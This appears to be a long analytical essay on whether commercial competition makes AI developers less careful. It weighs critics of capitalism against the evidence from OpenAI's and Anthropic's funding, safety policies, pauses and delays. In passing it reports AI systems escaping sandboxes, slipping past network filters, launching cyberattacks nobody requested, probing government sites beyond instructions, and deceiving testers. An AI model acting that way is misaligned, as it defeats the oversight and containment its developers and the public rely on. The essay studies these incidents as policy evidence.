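Private enterprise makes it easier for one reckless group to go ahead alone. Lovely mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which a single member of a group can cause harm that the others would have avoided. Suppose ten companies could build a dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. If six of the ten had to agree first, the chance would be about 1 in 7,000. A vote would help less than this if the companies' errors aren't independent, which is likely because their researchers read the same papers, and it wouldn't bind another country.

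### Competition makes caution expensive

A monopolist could ignore harm to others as easily as a company with rivals could, but competition also puts pressure on companies whose owners care about everybody. If such a company spends longer on safety, customers and investors may switch to a less careful rival, and the world ends up using that rival's AI. Lovely quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who doubted whether intentions matter much under such intense competition.

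The faster AI improves, the further a company falls behind its rivals when it takes extra time for testing. Suppose the length of the tasks that the best AI systems can complete doubles every four months. A company that spends two extra months on testing will then release a system that can handle tasks only about 70% as long as those its rivals' newest systems can handle. If the doubling took four years, the figure would be 97%, and few customers would notice. Rapid progress therefore puts careful companies at a much greater disadvantage, at a time when people understand the new systems least.

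In Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), the media scholar Nick Couldry uses OpenAI as an example of this pressure. On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI was losing its ability to check its models by reading their written reasoning. Couldry thinks this was reason enough to stop development. Pachocki instead proposed to "pace" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. He wrote that such self-improvement was the only way to stay at the frontier.

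Couldry argues that that reasoning is a symptom and that "the disease is capitalism". He thinks developing such powerful computing almost entirely for corporate profit, national economic competition and efficiency will inevitably conflict with human survival.

Pachocki's remark is weaker evidence than that. A company chasing profit would want to stay at the frontier, but so would a scientist who thinks his rivals are more reckless, or a government laboratory in an arms race. Inevitability is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision three weeks later, which Couldry acknowledges, to hold back a model it had planned to release. Delay was still possible, though competition had made it disadvantageous.

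Competition also favours safety when customers want it. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, point out in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (2026) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have prioritised fixing systems that mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks. A business will pay for an AI agent that won't delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that cannot help a stranger make a biological weapon. Competition should therefore produce AI that is fairly safe for the customer but not safe enough for everyone else.

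So the mechanism works only if precautions slow a company down or make its product less useful, customers won't pay for them, and no common rule forces rivals to take them too.

### Buyers pay more for AI that replaces people

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Lovely's 2026 book *Obsolete* describes AGI as a new type of machine that produces labour instead of goods. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the book, explains that such a machine would free the owners of capital from depending on workers.

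An AI agent that replaces a worker could sell for much more than a tool that assists one. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, a tool that makes her 20% more productive is worth roughly $20,000 a year to her employer, while an agent that does her whole job is worth up to $100,000. If the employer pays someone $50,000 a year to check the agent's work, the agent is worth at most $50,000. The employer therefore has the same reason to cut human oversight as any other labor cost.

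Autonomy can make an AI system's mistakes more dangerous. If a tool misinterprets a request, a person can discard the bad answer, but an agent may have already acted on its misinterpretation before anyone checks. O'Neill and colleagues therefore prefer "tool AI", specialised systems that people use to solve particular problems. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. They also cite a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

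In his 2024 essay, Lovely predicted that market pressure would lead companies to give AI systems more and more autonomy. Several sceptics had told him they saw no convincing evidence that AI was becoming more autonomous. His prediction has held up much better than their doubts, because companies now routinely sell agents that work for hours without supervision.

Capitalism is less clearly the cause. Sanders and Schneier imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or the managers of the practice could give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. They say market incentives will determine which happens. But a public hospital with a year-long waiting list might also use the assistant to see more patients instead of giving each patient more time, even if it kept all five doctors. Any organisation with more work than its staff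 can do has a use for labour-saving AI, and armies want autonomous weapons whether or not anyone profits from them.

The critics therefore need to show that markets favour autonomy more strongly than other systems would, and that safer tools could have done much of the same work. Sanders and Schneier offer one comparison, an AI model called Apertus, which public institutions in Switzerland built using existing public computers, hydropower and data they were licensed to use. So developers with different incentives do build different models. But Apertus is not among the world's most capable models, so it is weak evidence of what a public developer would do if it were close to building a superintelligence.

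### Companies can spend AI profits on influence

Governments can deal with all of these problems by taxing risky releases, making every company run the same tests, or requiring human approval for an agent's most dangerous actions. But AI companies may be able to prevent such laws.

Suppose a safety rule would cost one company $3 billion a year and would be worth $50 a year to each of 300 million people, or $15 billion in total. The rule is clearly worth having, but the company would spend up to $3 billion a year to stop it, while no citizen has reason to spend more than $50 a year to support it. To match the company's spending, the people who benefit would have to organise in enormous numbers.

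Lovely cites an estimate that AI lobbying spending in the United States reached about $94 million in the first quarter of 2023 alone. In the European Union, technology companies spent €113 million on lobbying that year. By comparison, AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received about $144 million in 2022, and much of that paid for research. The American figure is probably too high, because lobbyists there do not have to report how much they spend on each subject. Lobbying also doesn't always succeed. Microsoft tried and failed to keep the models behind products like ChatGPT out of the EU's AI Act.

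Companies do not always want weaker rules. A large developer might welcome an expensive licence that its smaller rivals could not afford. Companies and their owners also disagree with one another. The Jacobin review notes that the AI debate has put Elon Musk on the same side as a large trade union and against the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The mechanism works only if companies that want weaker rules can outspend or outmanoeuvre everyone who wants stronger ones.

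AI could make that more likely by replacing workers. People whose labour is in demand can strike, pay union dues and fund political campaigns. If AI did most of the work, they would lose much of that power, and the income would go to the AI's owners. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2021 that power would shift from labour to capital and that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted. Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that a concentration of capital could gradually corrode liberal democracy even if the AI never malfunctioned.

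### Growth, private ownership or corporate power?

People who blame the economy for AI risk often disagree about which part is responsible. Some blame the pursuit of growth, some private ownership, and some the concentration of power in a few companies.

O'Neill and colleagues are mainly critics of growth, though they also want to change who owns the companies. Dave Rollo's *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI* (2026) likewise connects the pursuit of growth for its own sake with unrestrained technological development. These critics argue that AI could wreck the environment even if it did exactly what its users wanted and companies were careful, because efficiency gains tend to lead people to produce and consume more, which economists call the rebound effect. If AI made output grow by 20% a year while the resources needed for each unit of output fell by 5% a year, total resource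 use would be about 14 times higher after twenty years.

Critics of private ownership want someone other than shareholders to control AI. Nuno Teles, in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), expects employers to use AI to hold down pay, but thinks it could relieve people of drudgery if workers had power and the public controlled it. This position is hard to reconcile with the argument that markets shape what developers build. If companies have designed AI to replace workers, a government that takes over those companies will inherit that design. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticises socialists on similar grounds, for treating technology as "a neutral kit" that will serve the common good once better institutions control it.

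Sanders and Schneier object mainly to concentrated power. They want stricter antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on profits, and they want companies to pay for the environmental damage they do. Unlike Couldry, they don't want to slow AI down. Most of what they call capitalism problems, such as who pays for the electricity and whether publishers get paid, have little to do with extinction. Lovely has also moved towards narrower targets since he wrote of capitalism versus humanity. According to the Jacobin review, his book traces both AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes to competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability.

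An economy can have any of these features without the others. Japan has grown very slowly since the 1990s, but private companies still compete there. The Soviet Union pursued growth without private ownership, and one of Lovely's readers pointed out that it built plenty of dangerous technology. A country could break up its giant AI companies and keep private ownership.

A reform aimed at one feature of the economic system can also make another source of risk worse. Breaking up AI companies could spread power more widely but intensify the race between them, while merging them could have the opposite effects. Ending growth could also intensify the race. When a market stops growing, a company can expand only by taking customers from its rivals, so it has more to lose if one of them wins.

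Critics of capitalism disagree about whether the risk of extinction is real. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders' warnings make their products seem worth an enormous investment and distract people from the damage AI is already doing. A day later, Jacobin published Leigh Phillips's opposing article, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which calls for workers and state regulators to confront the danger together.

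Lovely had already considered the sales-pitch theory in 2024 and found it unlikely. Most of the nearly 700 people who had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction were academics, and none were Meta executives or employees of Amazon, Apple or IBM. But the heads of the leading AI labs did sign. Their motives don't settle whether the danger exists, since people can exaggerate a real risk to sell a product.

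### From a growing economy to an AI that pursues growth

O'Neill and colleagues write that if developers build AGI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". This is the weakest step in their paper. A superintelligence with that goal might then treat people as resources for its own expansion, much like the paperclip machine.

The paper doesn't explain how this training would happen. GDP growth results from millions of separate decisions, and hardly anyone who makes those decisions is aiming at it. A baker in a growing economy learns to bake bread, not to increase GDP. Similarly, the rewards developers use to train a language model don't depend on GDP. They first train the model to predict text, then reward it for answers that people rate highly or for correct solutions to math and programming problems.

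A company could, however, tell an AI system to make as much money as possible. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a think tank, told Lovely that anyone worried about capitalism today should worry even more about an economy run by AI systems "explicitly trained to maximize profit". This danger is more believable, but it assumes that the system ends up with the goal its developers rewarded, and misalignment means that it doesn't. If training reliably passed on the developers' goals, most of the technical problem would be solved and the choice of goal would matter enormously, as O'Neill and colleagues say. If it didn't, even an AI built by a post-growth cooperative could end up with a goal that nobody chose.

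Sanders and Schneier describe a way commerce already affects AI behaviour, although they classify it as a problem of technology, not capitalism. Leading models flatter users and give confident answers without good evidence because developers choose to train models that please people. People tend to rate agreeable answers higher, so the model learns to agree with them, and satisfied users come back. Companies will keep whatever behaviour sells, and some of it may be dangerous even if no AI system cares about the size of the economy.

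O'Neill and colleagues suggest a different goal for AI, which is to get humanity into the "Doughnut" devised by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum that people need, and its outer ring marks the limits of what the environment can stand. O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine a paperclip-style disaster from an AI given this goal than from one told to maximise GDP. An AI with a target it can reach does have less reason to seek ever more resources. But it might still take control from people to make sure that humanity never missed the target. Careless wording would be dangerous too, because an AI could ensure that nobody goes without by killing everyone. A company in a growth economy can also give an AI limited goals, such as booking a flight for under $400.

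Their argument doesn't require the AI to have growth as a goal. They also expect a post-growth economy to have a milder race between companies and to build AI for its social benefits, and either change could lower the risk whatever the AI's goals were. Most of that reduction would come from changes to competition and profit, but the pursuit of growth could still matter through politics. A government that relies on growth to pay for pensions and service its debts will find it hard to delay a technology that promises to double the economy in seven years.

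## What do the AI companies' own decisions show about commercial pressure?

If commercial pressure makes AI companies less careful, they should tend to keep the safety promises that barely affect their business and weaken the ones that start to hurt it. A weakened promise is good evidence of this effect only if the same people would have kept it without investors to satisfy or rivals to beat. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful cases because both began with unusually strong promises, and their leaders have often explained why they changed them.

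### OpenAI's search for money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for everyone's benefit without having to earn a return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that a race to AGI could leave no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, a nonprofit, but gave a little over $130 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in.

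In November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. This showed that a board with the legal power to dismiss an executive may be unable to keep the company's staff if it does so. It was not simply a case of profit overruling safety, because the board had accused Altman of not being candid, not of releasing a dangerous model.

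OpenAI said in December 2024 that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. It planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the profit caps and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors and about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft got about 27%.

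OpenAI changed its structure twice when it needed money, and gave that need as the reason. This is strong evidence that the cost of computing changed the kind of organization OpenAI is. A nonprofit that refused the money would probably have fallen so far behind that nobody would be studying its safety decisions now.

The history gives less support to the claim that profit started the race to build advanced AI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI product to sell, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build such AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

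### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched each level of AI capability with safety measures. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, and to resume only when the measures caught up. The promise barely constrained the company at the time, because no model was close to the higher levels.

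Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that tests had failed to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, that governments had done little, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It replaced the promise with more openness, including regular public reports on risk.

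OpenAI had already made an exception of this kind in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

These are probably the clearest documents on competition, since both companies' safety rules take their rivals' behaviour into account. But a charity that feared a reckless rival could have written the same rules, so they don't show how much the companies feared losing customers and how much they feared a world run on someone else's AI.

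Anthropic's complaint about unclear thresholds suggests that commercial pressure could also weaken a company's safety practice without any change to its written policy. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, discusses a plan that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model was safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis. Because the pressure to continue is so strong, Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval.

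### Losses, contracts and votes

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. According to Fortune's account of a securities filing that month, the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times what it was a year earlier. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes.

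The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can pay for these commitments only if it keeps growing very fast, which will be hard if its models fall behind competitors'.

Shareholders have little say in Anthropic's decisions. Fortune reported that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

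Investors who were angry about a delayed model therefore couldn't vote the board out. This protects Anthropic from one kind of commercial pressure, but the trustees can't pay for its computing. If they appointed directors who wanted to stop training for a year, those directors would still face the same contracts, competitors and employees who own shares. A trust like this lets a board choose safety over profit, but does little to reduce the money the company would lose by doing so.

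### Why slow down and not stop?

In September 2026, senior figures at both companies called for slower progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. He had some reason not to say this, because Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

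Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the start-up Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

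Amodei proposed "pacing", which means giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outsiders enough time to check, but he did not want to halt training. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief.

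The head of a government laboratory could give every one of those reasons, but an executive who cared mostly about profit would also prefer to talk about authoritarian states, so the reasons don't rule out a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applied to everybody would tend to preserve its lead. When Amodei called for binding safety tests in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's interests largely coincide here with what Amodei thinks is good for the world, so his essays can't show which of the two motivates him.

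OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for caution in *An Alien Mind* three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On the same day, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

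Pachocki's main reason for continuing was that if other people build dangerous AI, somebody needs AI strong enough to protect computer systems from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, adds that Pachocki is ultimately counting on AI systems to do alignment research, which also requires capable models. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but prioritised automated research. Mowshowitz blames competitive pressure for that choice. Pachocki's own explanation was the urgency of recursive self-improvement and of automating alignment research. A lab with no competitors might have found automating alignment research just as urgent.

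The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026) objects that Pachocki wants OpenAI to be the fastest and also wants everyone to slow down, and that only the first can happen. It advises China to keep its own pace, arguing that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down. Such advice gives American developers a reason to continue that has little to do with their shareholders.

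People who don't run AI companies also disagree about whether one company should stop alone. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) argues that if a global pause proves impossible, careful companies should wait until the last moment to pause. A company six months ahead of a reckless rival can stop for six months before the rival catches up. If it waits until the brink of superintelligence, it can spend those months studying models that are much more like the dangerous ones than today's are. Alexander admits that this plan is dangerous too.

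Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander argues against the weakest kind of pause. A company could stop improving its models, move the staff to alignment and to its products, and resume if nobody followed. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about one another.

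A company could share Alexander's concerns and still refuse to stop alone, so its refusal is weak evidence about its interest in profit. Refusing Irving's version would be stronger evidence, because under that version the company could keep selling its existing models.

### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI has paused training more than once. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in the summer of 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test AI. On 20 September, an agent in another sandbox found a gap in the network filter and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

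No law required OpenAI to pause training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) says that in the same week Donald Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But OpenAI was under a different kind of political pressure. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites.

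The pause in training probably had a modest commercial cost. The Beijing newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) notes that ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for businesses ran as usual. OpenAI also released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the escape. It was short of computing power, and a pause in training can free computers to serve paying customers. Earlier that month it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI did permanently lose some work, because it decided not to restart the training run in which the escape happened.

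Withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra looks more expensive. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model deceived researchers in tests and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

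This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI will release anything it can sell. But a business doesn't want an agent that lies to it and opens apps without permission, and Sanders and Schneier observed that companies fix faults of this kind for commercial reasons anyway. A model that behaved perfectly for customers and was dangerous only to other people would be a harder test. The sacrifice was also short, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

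Anthropic has also made sacrifices. After its models escaped from test environments, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. It later delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

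A rough calculation shows why he might think so. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter. If growth at that rate were delayed by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower, or $4 billion less in a quarter that would otherwise have brought in $25 billion. That is close to an upper limit, since customers would keep buying more of the existing models during the delay.

A delay that hurts a company in a close race may give the rest of the world very little extra time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

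Anthropic's new waiting period is better evidence of the pressure it is under. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days at first, which is roughly four to six times as long. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment, and some of the gap may be ordinary caution about an untested rule, but the rest looks like the effect of competition. Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months.

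Such decisions are strong evidence that a company puts safety first only if a profit-first company would be much less likely to make them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person thinks a company is equally likely to put profit first or to be willing to give up a lot of profit for safety. After an embarrassing incident, a profit-first company might take an eleven-day pause with a probability of 70%, and a safety-first company with a probability of 90%. Seeing the pause should raise the person's estimate that the company puts safety first from 50% to 56%. If the company instead shelved a popular and well-behaved model for a year, which a profit-first company would do with a probability of 5% and a safety-first company with a probability of 50%, the estimate should rise to 91%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly done anything so costly.

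### What the employees fear

That may change if the companies' most powerful models stay dangerous. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

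These employees' fears are worth taking seriously because they know more about the models than almost anyone outside the companies, and many probably own shares that would lose value in a long halt. But frightened employees are more likely than calm ones to talk to a journalist, and we can't tell from the report how many of their colleagues agree with them. They were also predicting what executives would do, rather than describing a dangerous release that had already happened.

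OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

The employees were also discussing whether to keep the best models for use inside the companies. This would remove the temptation to sell a dangerous model, but the companies would give up a lot of revenue. They could still be tempted to use a dangerous model to build its successor, work that now provides much of the competitive advantage and that outsiders see least. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

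### The same market, different grades

Competing AI companies differ in how careful they are, which suggests that the market alone doesn't decide this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the leading developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−.

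Company leaders therefore have real freedom to choose. All eight developers were competing for customers and computing power, yet some published much more about their safety work and tested their models more thoroughly than others. Being careful hadn't ruined the companies with the best grades, which were among the commercial leaders. But their success could explain their caution, since a company that is ahead can more easily afford a large safety team.

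Amodei thinks competition can even spread good practice. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the policy. This is his own account, and he has an incentive to believe it. But AI companies do compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety.

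The grades hardly differed on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control, and no company got better than a D. Commercial pressure could explain this, because customers don't pay for that kind of preparation. But the grades could also be this low because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and the index can't distinguish between these explanations. The experts also rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive developer may get a worse grade than its practices deserve.

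### No comparison group

To find out whether private ownership makes AI developers less careful, we would want to compare companies with similar developers of another kind, but nearly all the organisations that build the most capable models are companies. Anything they have in common could therefore come from being companies, from the technology, or from rivalry between countries.

Comparing the companies with one another reveals only a little about whether legal form affects caution. Anthropic has an unusual trust and a relatively good safety grade, but people who were already worried about AI founded it and designed the trust, and they might have run an ordinary company just as carefully. Comparing OpenAI before and after its restructurings is difficult because much else changed. Between 2015 and 2025 it went from having no products to having hundreds of millions of users, and it came to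 face several strong rivals. Any change in its caution could be due to those developments instead.

Researchers could still measure the effect of commercial pressure without finding a developer free of it, because the pressure varies with a company's finances and how close its rivals are to launching a model. If companies consistently tested for less time when money was short or a rival was about to launch, that would be good evidence that commercial pressure reduces caution. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but that some had less than a week with a later OpenAI model. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Two models are too few to tell whether efficiency or hurry explains the difference, but researchers might be able to tell by comparing testing times for every major release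 with each company's finances and its rivals' launch dates.

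## Could AI that serves the market perfectly still ruin humanity?

Longer testing helps if the danger comes from AI systems that misbehave, but Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, describes a danger from systems that behave as intended. In the central thought experiment of *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, developers have learned to give a superintelligence whatever goals they choose, and companies use it to do what markets reward. He argues that this could still leave humans "either absent or exploited for no purpose".

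### How companies could outgrow their owners

Pueyo sets his experiment in an extreme version of neoliberalism, in which governments create and support markets but otherwise leave them alone. He draws on economists who think that companies in such markets tend to maximise their growth. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies that grow faster come to make up more of the economy, much as organisms that leave more offspring come to make up more of a population.

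A company's growth relies heavily on its retained earnings, the income it keeps to reinvest. For all companies together, Pueyo writes these as

RE = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + δ)*K* − *g*.

- *F* is what the companies produce. It depends on natural resources and the state of the environment as well as on labour and machines.
- *wL* is the wage multiplied by the amount of labour.
- *K* is capital, including intelligent machines. Each year companies pay households a return *i* on it, as dividends and interest, and a fraction δ of it wears out.
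- *g* is the tax that companies pay, minus what they get back from governments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's companies produce $100 trillion a year. They pay 2 billion workers $27,500 each, or $55 trillion in total. They have $300 trillion of capital, on which they pay households 5% ($15 trillion) in dividends and interest and lose another 5% ($15 trillion) to wear. After $10 trillion in taxes, they retain $5 trillion. If they paid no wages, dividends, interest or taxes, they would retain $85 trillion.

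Economic selection would therefore push all these payments down. Wages would fall to zero if machines did everything more cheaply. Pueyo doesn't assume they would, because machines need scarce minerals, while human bodies consist of elements that nature recycles. People might remain the cheaper option for simple work, but they would earn only enough to survive and keep working. Companies would also use AI to make people want to work and shop more. Taxes would fall to whatever governments could negotiate for serving the market, and automated systems would make more and more of the governments' decisions.

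Paying owners slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital. If one pays out 30% of its earnings and the other pays out nothing, the first grows by 7% a year and the second by 10%. The second is about four times as large as the first after 50 years, and about 16 times as large after 100. Pueyo concludes that companies that pay households would probably lose out to companies with no real owners, or to ones owned only by other companies.

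People without wages or dividends could not buy anything. Companies would then produce mainly for one another, making machines to make more machines. Pueyo thinks this would serve no purpose but would happen anyway if the companies that did it grew fastest.

Bostrom is more optimistic about such an economy because, if output became astronomically large, even a tiny share of it would make everyone rich. Pueyo replies that most of the growth might be in things like online services, while land and food stayed scarce. Suppose the economy grew 1,000-fold and people received 0.1% of its income. Together they would have as much money as humanity has today. But if companies wanted the same land for energy and data centres, and food and housing became ten times as expensive, most people would be much poorer than they are now.

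Pueyo, an ecologist, compares people who live off the profits of such companies to parasites, which take resources from organisms that process information better than they do. Natural parasites usually die in large numbers and survive by reproducing intensively, and he can't imagine an equivalent strategy for shareholders. He finds some hope in this, since the rich would have as much reason as anyone to want a different economy. He recommends degrowth.

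### Owners, outside money and taxes

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares the two companies rather than the people who own them. The owners of the company that pays no dividends hold shares in a company four times as large as the other, and they can vote for a dividend at any time. The other company's owners have received dividends every year. If they reinvested them at 10%, they are just as rich. They have fallen behind only if they spent the money, and even then their company is 29 times its original size.

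So the same process could happen entirely among humans, and the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect it to. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), they argue that if AI automates all work, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated investors will end up owning almost everything. That would be extremely unequal, but some humans would still be in charge.

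Owners as a class can lose out only if some companies have no owners, and somebody has to give those companies their first capital. Suppose ownerless companies start with a thousandth as much capital as ordinary ones. If all companies earn 10% a year and the ordinary ones pay out 30% of their earnings, the ownerless ones take about 250 years to catch up. If AI raises returns to 100% a year, they take a little over 40 years.

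But owners in a very rich economy would need to spend far less than 30% of their earnings. If they spent 1%, their companies would grow by 9.9% a year instead of 10%. After 50 years, an ownerless company that started at the same size would be only about 5% larger, and one that started at a thousandth of the size would take about 7,600 years to catch up. In a large economy, the cost of keeping humans comfortable would be a serious handicap only if people's spending grew as fast as the economy.

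Companies can also grow on investors' money, as the loss-making Anthropic has done. Investors hope to get back more than they put in, so a company that promised never to pay them would struggle to raise money. Outside finance therefore gives companies with owners an advantage over ownerless ones. This advantage would disappear if ownerless companies already held nearly all capital, but Pueyo has to explain how that would come about, so he can't assume it.

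Taxes are a third obstacle. If every company has to pay the same tax, none gains an advantage by paying less, and the government can give the money to people who no longer earn wages. But companies can move. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel call a global and highly progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. The economist Brian Albrecht, replying in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), points out that such scenarios involve many separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

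Pueyo also considers taxes and regulation but doubts they would last, because globalisation has already moved power from governments to markets, societies will become dependent on automated companies, and those companies will get better at shaping what voters want. These political concerns may turn out to be right, but the equation doesn't support them. It only shows what selection would favour in the scenario Pueyo chose, where governments do nothing.

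### Batteries, steel and mining robots

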